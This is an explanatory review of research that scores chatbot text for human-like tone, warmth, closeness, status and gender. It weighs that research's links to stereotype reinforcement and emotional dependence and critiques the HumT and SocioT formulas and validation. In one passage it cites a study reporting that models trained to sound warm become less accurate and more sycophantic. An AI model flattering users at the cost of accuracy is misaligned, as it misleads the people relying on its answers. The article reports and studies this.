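# Warmth, competence, status and gender in the language of AI chatbots, and their link to stereotyping and emotional dependence

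## How people judge a speaker

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), computer programs that learn to write from an enormous body of text. People who read a chatbot's answers form an impression of someone behind them, even though the chatbot has no face and often no voice. That someone can seem friendly or cold, capable or not, a servant or a boss, and sometimes a woman or a man. Social psychologists have long studied how people form such impressions of one another, and they call the scales people use, such as warmth or status, dimensions of social perception. Researchers now apply those scales to chatbots, partly because some suspect that certain ways of speaking do harm. A chatbot that sounds like an eager female assistant might strengthen stereotypes about women, and one that sounds like a close friend might leave people emotionally dependent on it.

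A chatbot asked for the capital of Malawi could reply "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" or "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, use this pair, among others, to illustrate human-like tone, the degree to which a text sounds like a particular person rather than an impersonal source. Both replies are correct. The first could come from an encyclopedia and reveals nothing about its writer. The second sounds like someone who is glad to help, informal with the questioner, and slightly unsure of an easily checked fact. A reader might well like that speaker more but rely less on the answer.

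### Warmth and competence

The stereotype content model is based on the distinction between liking someone and thinking them able. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, reason that a person meeting a stranger needs to know what the stranger intends towards them and whether the stranger can carry it out. Warmth is perceived good intent, and competence is perceived ability to act on one's intentions. Psychologists often divide warmth further into trustworthiness and sociability, since a person can have one without the other (a charming swindler is sociable but not trustworthy).

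To test whether warmth and competence distinguish real stereotypes, Fiske and colleagues asked 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts to rate 23 social groups on five-point scales. Raters had to report how American society views each group, not their own opinions, so the ratings show which stereotypes people believe to be current. About half of the groups had a mixed stereotype, high on one dimension and low on the other. On average, students rated a cluster that included rich people, Asians, Jews and feminists 4.04 for competence and 3.12 for warmth, and a cluster that included housewives, elderly people and blind people 2.49 for competence and 3.62 for warmth. In a second study, with better scales and a new list that included the raters' own groups, the share of clearly mixed stereotypes fell to about a third. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* reports a similar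 pattern in a survey there, with 35 of 41 groups scoring differently on warmth and competence.

Fiske and colleagues tie each combination to a group's perceived place in society and to an emotion.

| Stereotype | Perceived position | Typical emotion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, not competent | Low status, not competing | Pity, sympathy | Elderly people, housewives |
| Competent, not warm | High status, competing | Envy, jealousy | Rich people, feminists |
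| Warm and competent | High status, not competing | Pride, admiration | One's own group, close allies |
| Neither | Low status, competing for resources | Contempt, anger | Welfare recipients |

*Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) later extended the model from emotions to how people treat different groups. People actively help the elderly, for instance through charity, but also harm them passively, for instance by isolating them in nursing homes. They are most openly hostile to groups they see as neither warm nor competent. A stereotype can therefore harm a group even when it is partly flattering. Fiske and colleagues argue that the "warm but incompetent" stereotype helps keep a group subordinate, because the supposed incompetence justifies its low position and the supposed warmth rewards it for staying there.

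People rate different groups of women differently on warmth and competence. Students rated housewives about one and a half points higher on warmth than on competence, and businesswomen almost a point higher on competence than on warmth. In the second study, the general category "women" scored high on both, though three quarters of the raters were women. Anyone who argues that a feminine-sounding chatbot strengthens "the" stereotype of women therefore has to say which stereotype they mean, which is usually that of the housewife or the secretary.

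### Status and closeness

Fiske and colleagues proposed that people infer a group's competence from its status, meaning social rank or power, and its coldness from competition. Across the 23 groups, perceived status correlated with perceived competence at 0.98 among students and 0.97 among the other adults, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Competition and warmth correlated at −0.68 and −0.53 for the same two samples.

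A correlation of 0.98 between status and competence could mean that the researchers measured one thing twice. They reply that prestigious jobs and economic success differ from skill and intelligence, and that a resentful public might easily have believed that those at the top inherited their position or cheated. In the second study, the researchers removed education from the status scale because it overlapped with intelligence, and the correlation stayed at 0.98. Durante, Fiske and colleagues (2012), in *Nations' Income Inequality Predicts Ambivalence in Stereotype Content*, found similar correlations across countries, averaging about 0.9 and ranging from 0.74 to 0.99.

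This is why researchers sometimes measure status in place of competence. Cheng and colleagues do so for chatbot text, because they could not separate how competent an answer sounded from the topic of the question. The substitution is reasonable, but it goes further than the evidence supports. The correlations near 0.9 are between group scores averaged over many raters, which removes most of the disagreement between people. When Fiske and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each rater, it averaged 0.83 among students and 0.64 among the other adults. More importantly, a group's status consists of things like good jobs and money, which a sentence cannot have. A sentence can only suggest its speaker's status, by sounding like someone who gives orders or someone who begs for favours, and a person who begs for favours may be highly competent. Status was also nearly unrelated to warmth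 in the first study (0.04 and −0.09), so the general link between status and stereotypes would not explain why some kind of text sounded both warm and low in status.

Social closeness is how intimate a speaker seems to be with the listener. Unlike warmth, it describes a relationship. A receptionist can be warm to a stranger, and brothers who have quarrelled can be cold to each other and remain close. Cheng and colleagues, summarising earlier work, say that politeness and formality signal unfamiliarity, while slang and casual phrasing signal closeness. Impressions of warmth and closeness still tend to go together. *Media exposure, perceived stereotype accessibility, and national image formation*, a study of how Chinese people see Germany, calls warmth the most direct predictor of liking and of perceived closeness.

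### "Women's language" or powerless language

The words "I'm pretty sure" in the chatty answer about Malawi are a hedge, and hedges appear on the best-known list of features that linguists have associated with women. Robin Lakoff (1973), in *Language and Woman's Place*, drew up most of that list by examining her own speech and that of her acquaintances. *"Women's Language" in Supreme Court Oral Arguments* (Núñez, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out her account in detail. According to Lakoff, women hedge more than men ("somewhat", "generally"), intensify more ("very", "really") and add more questions to the ends of statements ("isn't that true?"). She also says they use politer forms and more correct grammar, avoid strong swear words, and use adjectives such as "lovely" and precise colour terms such as "mauve".

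Lakoff thought this style kept women down. A hedge makes the speaker sound uncertain, and a question at the end of a statement makes her sound as if she has no view of her own. Girls learn the style early and are ridiculed either way, as unfeminine if they refuse it and as unable to think clearly if they adopt it. Society can then deny women power on the grounds that the way they talk proves them unfit for it.

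William O'Barr and Bowman Atkins looked for the features on Lakoff's list in North Carolina trial courts and arrived at a different explanation. According to Githens (1991), *A Theory of "Powerless Language"*, they studied court cases for 30 months and illustrated their findings with three women and three men who had testified. A 68-year-old housewife and a male ambulance driver both used the features often. A woman doctor and a policeman, who testified as experts, used them rarely. O'Barr and Atkins concluded that the style was "neither characteristic of all women nor limited to only women" and had more to do with lack of social power than with sex. Six witnesses are very few, and Githens suggests that nervousness could account for some of the hedging. O'Barr and Atkins also granted that the two explanations overlap, since so many American women held positions with little power. A listener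 who grows up in such a society could easily learn to associate the style with both women and low power.

Fifty years of further work have not settled the matter. Núñez and colleagues searched 6,063 transcripts of arguments before the US Supreme Court, more than 1.5 million turns of speech, for four of the features: hedges, intensifiers, very polite forms and hesitations. Women used all four more than men did, which supports Lakoff's description. But male Justices used more of them than male advocates, who have less power in the courtroom, so low power cannot be the full explanation. Perhaps Justices hedge out of courtesy. The linguist Janet Holmes has argued that hedges in general express interpersonal warmth, not tentativeness. If that is right, the same hedge can make a speaker sound kinder, less capable, or both, depending on who speaks and where.

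For chatbots, how listeners respond matters more than how women actually talk. Núñez and colleagues cite courtroom experiments in which witnesses who used the "powerful" style, with few of Lakoff's features, struck people as more competent, intelligent and trustworthy, though at least one later critic disputes the effect. In an experiment by the psychologist Linda Carli, speaking tentatively gave women more influence over men but less over other women. Some evidence suggests that jurors hear "women's language" from women who are not using it. Because expectations partly shape these judgments, researchers use "gender association" to mean how closely a text resembles the language people expect of women or of men, without implying that the speaker has a gender.

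### Who or what a measurement is about

A score for warmth or competence can concern three different parties, and studies that use the same words often measure different ones.

Some researchers measure how a text portrays people. For *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) collected 1,633 pairs, each consisting of a sentence from social media or a similar source and a person or group it concerns. Raters judged how trustworthy, sociable and competent the sentence made that person or group appear. In one post, the writer asks everybody who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can go on for grown-ups only. Raters gave the post's portrayal of religious people the lowest possible scores for sociability and competence.

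The writer of that post also makes an impression, probably a cold and rather self-assured one, which is separate from the scores for religious people. Measuring it means asking how the writer comes across. With chatbots, it is easy to overlook the difference between how they describe people and how they themselves sound. A chatbot could describe a woman engineer as brilliant while itself sounding like a timid secretary, and an audit of its descriptions would miss the problem.

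The user can also be the speaker who is judged. A model may infer from hedges, spelling or choice of topic that a user is an expert or a beginner, a man or a woman, and fit its answer to that guess. To study this, researchers have to examine the model's predictions or its internal workings.

Even for a single party, a score is only a number that a program computes from text. Whether readers perceive the quality it is meant to measure and what happens to them afterwards are separate questions.

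### From a feature of text to a harm

Cheng and colleagues, drawing on earlier critics of human-like machines, link warmth and closeness in chatbot text to emotional dependence, and link femininity combined with low status to the reinforcement of stereotypes. Stereotype reinforcement, in the sense used here, is a strengthening of people's generalised beliefs about a social group. For a deferential, feminine-sounding chatbot to bring it about, all of the following have to hold:

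1. The chatbot produces such language often enough for users to meet it.
2. Users hear in it a speaker who is female and of low status, and do not merely hear a polite machine.
3. They connect that impression with women in general. A user could just as well conclude that chatbots are servile and leave it there.
4. Their beliefs about women become stronger as a result, and stay so after the conversation ends.

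Analyzing text can establish only the first step. The later steps require human subjects, and the last also requires a comparison with similar people who used a chatbot that spoke differently.

Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot that shows itself in distress at separation, reliance, or a growing wish to return. For warm or close language to lead to dependence, the user has to perceive the warmth, take it as meant for them, and come back for it. Returning is not enough by itself, because people also return to things they simply find useful. The attachment must grow until the user relies on the chatbot or finds its absence painful. Lonely people may seek out warm chatbots, so warmth and dependence could appear together even if neither caused the other. Only an experiment that randomly assigns users to a warm chatbot or a less warm one can rule that out.

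### How a language model assigns probabilities

An LLM handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Malawi is", a good model gives a high probability to the beginning of "Lilongwe" and a minute one to "purple". The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

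P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the vertical bar means "given". Because the product shrinks rapidly as a text gets longer, researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into addition. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probabilities to real text, much of it from the web. After this stage, the model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training then makes the model a usable assistant. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

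Some of those examples are preference data, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. If raters kept choosing "Happy to help!" over the plain answer about Malawi, training on their choices would make cheerful openings more likely in answers to other prompts too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically train a separate model to predict the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate model. With either method, a chatbot's manner depends on which answers people reward, and developers can change it by rewarding different answers.

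A model can also assign a probability to text it did not write. A researcher can therefore compute how probable any sentence is after "she said" and after "it said". Cheng and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to build two scores. HumT measures human-like tone, and SocioT measures warmth, closeness, status and gender association.

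## HumT and SocioT: scoring a text by its likely speaker

Cheng and colleagues' HumT score uses a language model's probabilities to measure how much a text resembles something he or she might say. A model trained on enough English will assign probabilities that distinguish "I'd like to eat healthy" from a line of Python code. The SocioT scores replace "he" and "she" with other speakers, such as a friend and a stranger.

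### The calculation

To score a text s, Cheng and colleagues first cut it off after 300 characters, which is two or three sentences. They put each phrase, such as "He said" or "It said", in front of what remains and use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to compute a probability. They do this a hundred times per phrase and take the average. Then they divide the figure for one set of phrases by the figure for the opposite set and take the natural logarithm:

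T(s) = log [ P₊(s) / P₋(s) ]

P₊(s) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σ_w P(w + s₃₀₀)

Here w runs through the phrases of the positive set, s₃₀₀ is the shortened text, and i counts the n = 100 repetitions. P₋ is the same quantity for the negative set. A score above zero means the text is more probable after the positive phrases than after the negative ones.

| Score | Positive phrases | Negative phrases |
|---|---|---|
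| Human-like tone (HumT) | He said; She said | It said |
| Gender association | She said | He said |
| Social closeness | My wife / husband / girlfriend / boyfriend / partner / friend said | The stranger said |
| Status | He demanded / commanded / proclaimed | He asked / pleaded / mentioned |
| Warmth | The idol / mentor / lover / friend said | The dictator / examiner / enemy / stranger said |

Cheng and colleagues call the closeness score "social distance", although a positive value means closer. "Friend" and "stranger" appear in the phrases for both closeness and warmth, so those two scores will agree to some extent for any text.

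HumT scores only the first 300 characters of a text, so for a long chatbot answer it measures how the answer opens. The score would cover "Happy to help!" at the start but not "Got any other questions?" at the end. Cheng and colleagues cut the text there to avoid problems with splitting it into tokens, and they consider 300 characters enough to reveal the implied speaker.

The purpose of the hundred repetitions is less clear, because GPT-2 with fixed settings assigns the same probability to the same text every time. Cheng and colleagues mention only "noise" in the computation. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) describes the same step as bootstrap sampling, which estimates uncertainty by resampling at random. Neither explanation should change what the score measures.

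### A greeting and a line of code

Suppose GPT-2 assigned the probabilities below. All of them are invented, and each is an average per token.

| Text | After "He said" | After "She said" | After "It said" | HumT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello! How can I help you? | 0.110 | 0.114 | 0.100 | log(0.112 / 0.100) = 0.11 |
| return x + 1 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.050 | log(0.047 / 0.050) = −0.06 |

The greeting is more probable after a human subject, so it gets a positive score, while the code gets a negative one. The code is also less probable than the greeting in every column, but the division cancels that out, so a text doesn't get a lower score just because it is unusual.

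This example averages "He said" and "She said", whereas the printed formula adds them. Adding them would give the greeting log(0.224 / 0.100) = 0.81 and the code log(0.094 / 0.050) = 0.63, so the code would count as human-like too. A neutral text would score log 2, about 0.69, because two phrases are compared with one. For closeness, which compares six phrases with one, a neutral text would score log 6, about 1.79. The published scores are much lower. Cheng and colleagues report mean HumT scores below 0.15, give Python code as an example of a negative score, and plot closeness scores between roughly −0.1 and 0.5.

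The other departure is the average per token. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they divide by the length of the text, but they almost certainly do. Three hundred characters of English come to about 60 tokens. Even if GPT-2 gave each token a probability of one in ten, which would be generous, the log-probability of the whole text would be about −138. Cheng and colleagues plot log-probabilities that run only from 0 to about −10, which is what a per-token average would produce. It remains unclear whether they average or add the phrases before dividing by length, but adding them would distort the scores very little, since log 2 spread over 60 tokens is about 0.01.

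Another, smaller mismatch is that the formula includes the probability of the phrase itself, while the plot's caption refers to the probability of the text given the phrase. Including the phrase's probability would move the zero point, because "He said" is a much more common opening than "It said". Anyone reproducing the scores should settle these points from the code that Cheng and colleagues released, not the equation.

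### What a score of 0.08 means

Cheng and colleagues convert a mean score of 0.08 into e^0.08 ≈ 1.08 and interpret it as 1.08 times more likely to seem human-like. On the per-token reading, it means that GPT-2 gives each token, on average, a probability about 8% higher after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said". Over 60 tokens these differences multiply to e^4.8, so the whole passage is about 120 times as probable after a human subject. A passage of the same length that scores 0.04 is about 11 times as probable. The "4% difference" between two such texts is therefore a difference per token, which grows to a factor of about 11 over the whole passage.

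Neither number measures how many readers would think the text sounds like a person. HumT is useful for ranking texts and comparing averages, but a difference of 0.04 has no obvious meaning until someone shows how readers perceive it.

Length probably affects the score too. An opening "She said" should affect the probability of the next few words more than that of the fiftieth, so a short greeting can reach a more extreme score than a long paragraph in the same tone. Cheng and colleagues compared the highest-scoring quarter of texts with the lowest using LIWC-22, a program that counts words by category. The high-scoring texts had more pronouns (especially "I") and more markers of warmth, while the low-scoring texts had more words, longer sentences and longer words. Some of the difference in length surely reflects tone, since people speak more briefly than they write, but some could arise because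 length itself affects the score.

### Choosing the speakers

Cheng and colleagues chose their speakers using BERT, an older model that fills gaps in sentences. They put "___ said" before each of a collection of chatbot answers, used BERT to find the 15 most probable words for the gap, and kept the 200 words that came up most often. Many were occupations, and the occupation depended on the subject of the question, so an answer about antibiotics will suggest a doctor even if the advice is poor.

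Cheng and colleagues dropped competence because of this difficulty. If "the expert said" is more probable before a text on quantum mechanics than before one on pasta, the score measures the topic and not how able the writer sounds. They replaced competence with status, but nouns caused the same problem, because the nouns that differ in status are mostly occupations. They therefore used verbs, taking pairs with similar meanings from a lexicon that Maarten Sap and colleagues had built for a study of films. The lexicon lists verbs that give their subject more or less power. For example, a man who demands something sounds entitled to it, while a man who asks for it does not. All six phrases have "He" as the subject, which keeps gender constant.

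The choice of verbs also affects the status score. "Asked" normally introduces a question, so a question will tend to score low in status even if a judge is asking it. Cheng and colleagues' examples of low-status text include "What is cryptography?" and "How do you manage your time?" Their high-status examples include "Cook the turkey and other foods in advance" and a sentence about Advent. In the word counts, question marks went with low status and religious words with high status, perhaps because "proclaimed" is so common in religious writing. A chatbot that opens with "How can I help you?" therefore scores lower in status partly because the sentence is a question, not only because it is deferential. "What do you want?" would tend to score low too, although it isn't deferential.

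Cheng and colleagues also tried more explicit labels for the speaker, including "human", "robot", "AI" and "book". Scores built on these words barely correlated with HumT (about −0.08). The researchers concluded that each word carries too many associations, which is plausible, since hardly anyone writes "the human said" outside science fiction. The result also limits what HumT can mean. In ordinary English, "it said" usually refers to a company, a report or a sign, so a low score means that a text sounds like an institution or a document. Such a text can be impersonal without sounding like a machine.

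The exact choice of phrases within each set seems to matter little, because Cheng and colleagues got similar results after removing single phrases and pairs of phrases.

### Do people hear what the scores measure?

To compare the scores with human judgments, Cheng and colleagues had four students label texts. Each student labelled 600 texts, made up of 60 language model outputs and 60 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, for each of the five dimensions. For every text, they chose between two options, such as a human-like or a non-human-like source, or a feminine or a masculine person.

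The students agreed most on human-like tone and closeness. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was above 0.6 for both qualities, on chatbot text and on web text. It was above 0.4 for warmth and gender. For status, it was above 0.4 on chatbot text but only "fair" on web text, which usually means between 0.2 and 0.4. The students' ratings are therefore a weak standard for checking status scores on web text.

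Texts that most students labelled positive, for instance as warm, had higher average scores than the others on all five dimensions. The sign of the score also matched the label more often than expected by chance, though the evidence was weakest for status (p = 0.014 on both kinds of text). The smallest difference between the two groups was 0.78 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen positive text would outscore a randomly chosen negative one about 71% of the time at that difference. This is accurate enough for comparing thousands of answers, but too unreliable for judging a single one. The test may also overstate the scores' accuracy, because Cheng and colleagues picked texts from across the range of scores, and extreme cases are easier to label.

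The bigger weakness is that the students worked on closely related research and were familiar with the project. Cheng and colleagues defend this by saying that they wanted to capture dominant social views, and that raters need to understand the concepts to do so. Perhaps they do, but a sample of ordinary people would reveal dominant social views, and raters who know what a score is for may label texts in ways that fit it. Forcing raters to choose a gender adds to the worry. One of the texts with a masculine score states the value of Planck's constant, and someone who has to assign that sentence to a man or a woman has little to go on except stereotypes about physics.

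A later study gives the warmth score some support. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used the score to track models they were training to sound warmer, and human raters also perceived the trained models as warmer.

Cheng and colleagues also compared text written by people and by language models in response to the same prompts. The human text scored higher on HumT, by 4% in one dataset and 1% in another. Model outputs scored slightly higher than the web pages in C4. Most of the text on those pages was also written by people, so HumT does not detect human authorship, and a product manual gets a low score even if a person wrote it.

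### Which chatbot sounds more human?

Ayad and Mitra (2026) applied the scores to requests for moral judgment in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, and their work showed how far this notion of human-likeness differs from others. They imagine a man who wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party, quarrelled with his sister-in-law about it, and asks a chatbot who was in the wrong. In their view, he already treats the chatbot as human by asking, because a moral judgment requires values. They wanted to know whether chatbots' answers encourage him to see them this way.

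Ayad and Mitra started from 23 posts, one for each type of dilemma, on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conflicts. For each type, they had GPT-4.1 Mini write three new requests about each of ten relationships, such as a partner or a coworker, for a total of 690. Two people checked a sample of 100 and found that 85% met the criteria of being low-stakes, open to disagreement, and about a conflict between people. Ayad and Mitra then gave all 690 requests to four models and scored the answers for human-like tone, closeness and warmth. They also counted how many answers contained first-person words such as "I" or "we" outside quotation marks.

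All four models had positive average scores. GPT-4.1 Mini scored highest on all three dimensions and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowest. Yet GPT-4.1 Mini used the first person in only 11.88% of its answers, compared with 83.62% for Gemini. GPT-4.1 Mini tended to write sentences like "It sounds like your feelings are completely valid", which are friendly but don't mention the speaker.

This is surprising, because "I" was one of the words that Cheng and colleagues found most typical of high-scoring text. But both findings can be true, since a text with "I" can score higher than a similar text without it, while a model that rarely uses "I" scores higher overall for other reasons. Four models are also too few to establish a pattern either way. The two measurements may also cover different amounts of text. A single "I" anywhere in an answer counts as use of the first person, but if Ayad and Mitra kept the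 standard cut, HumT scored only the first 300 characters, so personal language later in the answer would not have affected the score.

Still, the reversal shows that "human-like" covers more than one quality. Gemini also gave an outright verdict in about 65% of its answers, while the other three models more often offered perspectives without one. Telling a man that he was wrong is arguably more human than assuring him that his feelings are valid. HumT was not designed to measure that difference, because Cheng and colleagues restrict it to tone and leave out other aspects of human-likeness, such as reasoning. The chatbot with the lowest HumT score is therefore not necessarily the least likely to make users think of a person.

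Ayad and Mitra also caution that the method assumes a human style is friendly, intimate and warm, and so may overlook people who are rude or cold. This criticism is fair when all three scores are read as signs of humanity, as Ayad and Mitra read them. It is less fair to HumT alone, since "He said" doesn't imply kindness. "I think pro-lifers are misguided" is one of the examples of a positive score, and "Shut up" should be far more probable after "He said" than after "It said", so cold people can sound human on this measure. If human-like chatbot text still turns out to be warm, one reason may be that developers rarely allow chatbots to be rude.

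### Other ways to measure human-likeness

HumT grew out of *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), an earlier measure by some of the same researchers of how far a sentence describes a thing as if it were a person. They hide the name of the thing and use RoBERTa, a model that fills gaps in text, to compare the probabilities of a human pronoun and "it" in its place. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between them, so a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as probable. Because only one gap is involved, the score has a plain meaning that a HumT score lacks. In a random sample of sentences about things such as algorithms and systems, the average was −3.28, which makes a non-human pronoun about 27 times as probable. Two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores, reached high agreement after two rounds (kappa 0.87), and found more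 anthropomorphism in sentences with above-average scores. AnthroScore measures how a text portrays a named thing, so it suits research on how people talk about AI. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), for example, uses it on public discussion of language models in health. It cannot score "Happy to help!", which describes nothing. HumT needs no named thing because it concerns the implied speaker.

Two newer measures start from what people write. *HAL* (2026) uses 32 traits that distinguish conversations between people from conversations between a person and an AI. A language model rates each conversation on every trait from 1 to 5, and a statistical model combines the ratings into an estimate of whether the speaker was human. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares whole collections of text. It counts grammatical features that the linguist Douglas Biber used to tell kinds of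 writing apart, then measures how much their distribution in a model's texts differs from their distribution in human texts. All seven models it tested differed from people, by amounts that depended on the kind of text. An encyclopedia entry by a human expert should look fully human on this second measure but impersonal on HumT, because HumT measures whether a text sounds like somebody talking rather than whether people write that way.

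### One language and one old model

The scores reflect the English that GPT-2 learned from, which is largely American. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but adapting the method to other cultures may not be as easy as they suggest. Turkish uses a single pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", so neither HumT nor the gender score translates directly. Status is a subtler problem, because a style that sounds powerless in one language may be ordinary courtesy in another.

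Cheng and colleagues also describe GPT-2 as much larger and more powerful than the gap-filling models of earlier work, but this depends on the version. The smallest GPT-2 has about as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the RoBERTa model behind AnthroScore, which has 125 million. One advantage of using an old model here is that its training text predates modern chatbots, so its probabilities reflect how people wrote before chatbots could influence them. However, its probabilities don't reflect anything that has changed since. One example of human-like text is "You can call me Claude". In 2019 Claude was simply a man's name, but a reader today might recognise it as a chatbot introducing itself.

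## Human-like tone, closeness, femininity and low status

Cheng and colleagues built the SocioT scores to find out what else changes when a chatbot sounds more human. By these scores, language model outputs with a more human-like tone also tended to sound socially closer (r = 0.87) and lower in status (r = −0.80) and, less strongly, more feminine (r = 0.47) and warmer (r = 0.45).

A straight-line relation with human-like tone accounts for about three quarters of the variation in closeness and almost two thirds of the variation in status, but only about a fifth of the variation in femininity and about a fifth in warmth. These shares are the squares of the correlations. Many human-like answers must therefore score below average on femininity, warmth or both.

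### Six collections of text

The outputs come from five datasets that record which of two answers to a prompt was better. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains conversations with an AI assistant, and UltraFeedback contains answers from many models that another model graded. LMSys comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots. PRISM comes from about 1,500 participants in 75 countries, who often discussed politics, religion and other contested subjects. Cheng and colleagues list SHP with the rest, although people on Reddit wrote its answers and upvotes record which ones were preferred. They also scored ordinary web text from C4.

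The four middle columns of the table give the correlation of HumT with each SocioT score, and the last column gives the correlation between femininity and status.

| Texts | Closeness | Status | Femininity | Warmth | Femininity and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.91 | −0.87 | 0.53 | 0.45 | −0.54 |
| PRISM | 0.88 | −0.82 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.53 |
| LMSys | 0.84 | −0.72 | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
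| SHP (Reddit answers) | 0.81 | −0.71 | 0.34 | 0.44 | −0.37 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.80 | −0.72 | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.37 |
| C4 (web text) | 0.59 | −0.46 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.25 |

Every correlation is statistically significant, but Cheng and colleagues used up to 100,000 texts per dataset, and in a sample that large even a correlation of 0.02 would be significant. The headline figures are somewhat stronger than the averages across the five preference datasets (0.85, −0.77, 0.41 and 0.40), probably because they come from pooling the texts.

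The pattern has the same direction in every dataset and is weakest in web text. Cheng and colleagues give two reasons why it is strong in chatbot text. Chatbot outputs are more often conversational than web pages are, and developers design chatbots to be friendly, so a chatbot that sounds human rarely sounds cold. The first reason fits the table better. The correlation between human-like tone and warmth is the same in the Reddit answers, which no developer made friendly, as in LMSys. In UltraFeedback, which consists of model outputs, the correlation is lower than in web text.

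The pattern also appears in human writing. When people answer each other's questions on Reddit, the answers that sound most like a particular person also score as closer, lower in status and more feminine, and the link is about as strong as in UltraFeedback.

### Talking and informing

Cheng and colleagues compared the word categories in the highest and lowest quarters of texts for each SocioT score, as they had done for HumT, and the lists were much the same. Personal pronouns go with closeness, femininity and warmth, and pronouns in general go with low status. Long sentences and an "analytic" style, which the word-counting program measures largely by frequent articles and infrequent pronouns, go with distance, masculinity, coldness and high status. Markers of warmth are among the features most typical of low-status text.

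These are roughly the features that separate speech from writing. Cheng and colleagues justify HumT with this distinction, citing Biber's contrast between intimate, emotional speech and abstract, impersonal writing. Their sample texts fit it too. "Thank you for sharing that" scores as close, but so does "David has 2 brothers", which is not intimate but sounds like something a person would say aloud. A sentence that begins by defining a capybara scores as distant. "Hello! How can I help you?" scores as feminine and "The Korean War broke out on June 25, 1950" as masculine, although here the subject may matter as much as the style.

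A mixture of conversational and informative text is enough to produce strong correlations. If a chatbot wrote only greetings and encyclopedia entries, and all greetings got one set of scores and all entries another, human-like tone would correlate perfectly with closeness, femininity and low status, even though the texts differed only in genre.

The published figures allow a rough test of how far this goes. Closeness and status correlate at between −0.75 and −0.89 in the preference datasets, so in chatbot text they are nearly opposite ends of one scale. If closeness stands in for how conversational a text is, a partial correlation can estimate how femininity (F) relates to status (S) among texts with the same closeness (C):

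r(F,S | C) = [r(F,S) − r(F,C) × r(S,C)] / √[(1 − r(F,C)²) × (1 − r(S,C)²)]

With closeness held constant, the correlation between femininity and status in PRISM weakens from −0.53 to (−0.53 + 0.54 × 0.88) / √[(1 − 0.54²)(1 − 0.88²)], or about −0.14. It is between −0.11 and −0.22 in the other preference datasets and −0.08 in web text. Among equally close texts, then, a more feminine one is only slightly lower in status. The positive correlation between human-like tone and warmth disappears when closeness is held constant, falling to between zero and −0.23.

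Most of the pattern could come from a single difference that all five scores reflect, the difference between talking to someone and setting out information. The four correlations are probably not separate findings about chatbots.

Closeness and status scores can shift, however, while the score for human-like tone (HumT) stays the same. Cheng and colleagues also scored replies from an experiment in which a language model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Compared with replies that failed, the convincing ones were less close, less warm, less feminine and higher in status, each by about 1%, but no different in human-like tone. People who resist persuasion may have drawn different replies from the model, so this is weak evidence about what makes a reply convincing.

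### Could the scoring method create the pattern?

Several of the scores use the same words, and they can correlate for that reason alone. HumT combines a text's probability after "He said" and after "She said", and the gender score divides the second by the first. A quirk that makes a text more probable after "She said" will therefore raise both scores, while one that favours "He said" will raise HumT and lower the gender score. Their effects on the correlation should roughly cancel out, unless GPT-2's probabilities vary more after "She said".

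The closeness and warmth scores both use the words "friend" and "stranger", which may inflate the correlation between the two scores (0.37 to 0.62 in the preference datasets). HumT uses neither word, so this overlap can't explain why either score correlates with HumT.

Every positive phrase for closeness begins with "My", while the negative phrase begins with "The". People write "my husband said" when they tell their own stories, but "the stranger said" appears mostly in fiction. The sample texts with low closeness include a passage about "the Doctor and his companions" and a description of a stone archway in a text-based game. The score may therefore partly separate personal anecdotes from fiction, and personal anecdotes also tend to sound human. Cheng and colleagues print the positive phrases for warmth with "The", but Ibrahim and colleagues, who reused the warmth score, describe them as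 beginning with "My". If Ibrahim and colleagues ran it that way, their version could have the same problem.

The word "asked", which makes questions score low in status, may help explain the correlation of −0.80. Chatbots ask questions when they turn conversational, for instance about how they can help or what the user meant, and these questions also sound human because they address somebody. The results held when Cheng and colleagues removed phrases singly and in pairs, so questions cannot be the whole explanation if "asked" was among the phrases removed. However, they give no figures for this check, and the other low-status verbs, "pleaded" and "mentioned", also suit conversation better than "proclaimed" does.

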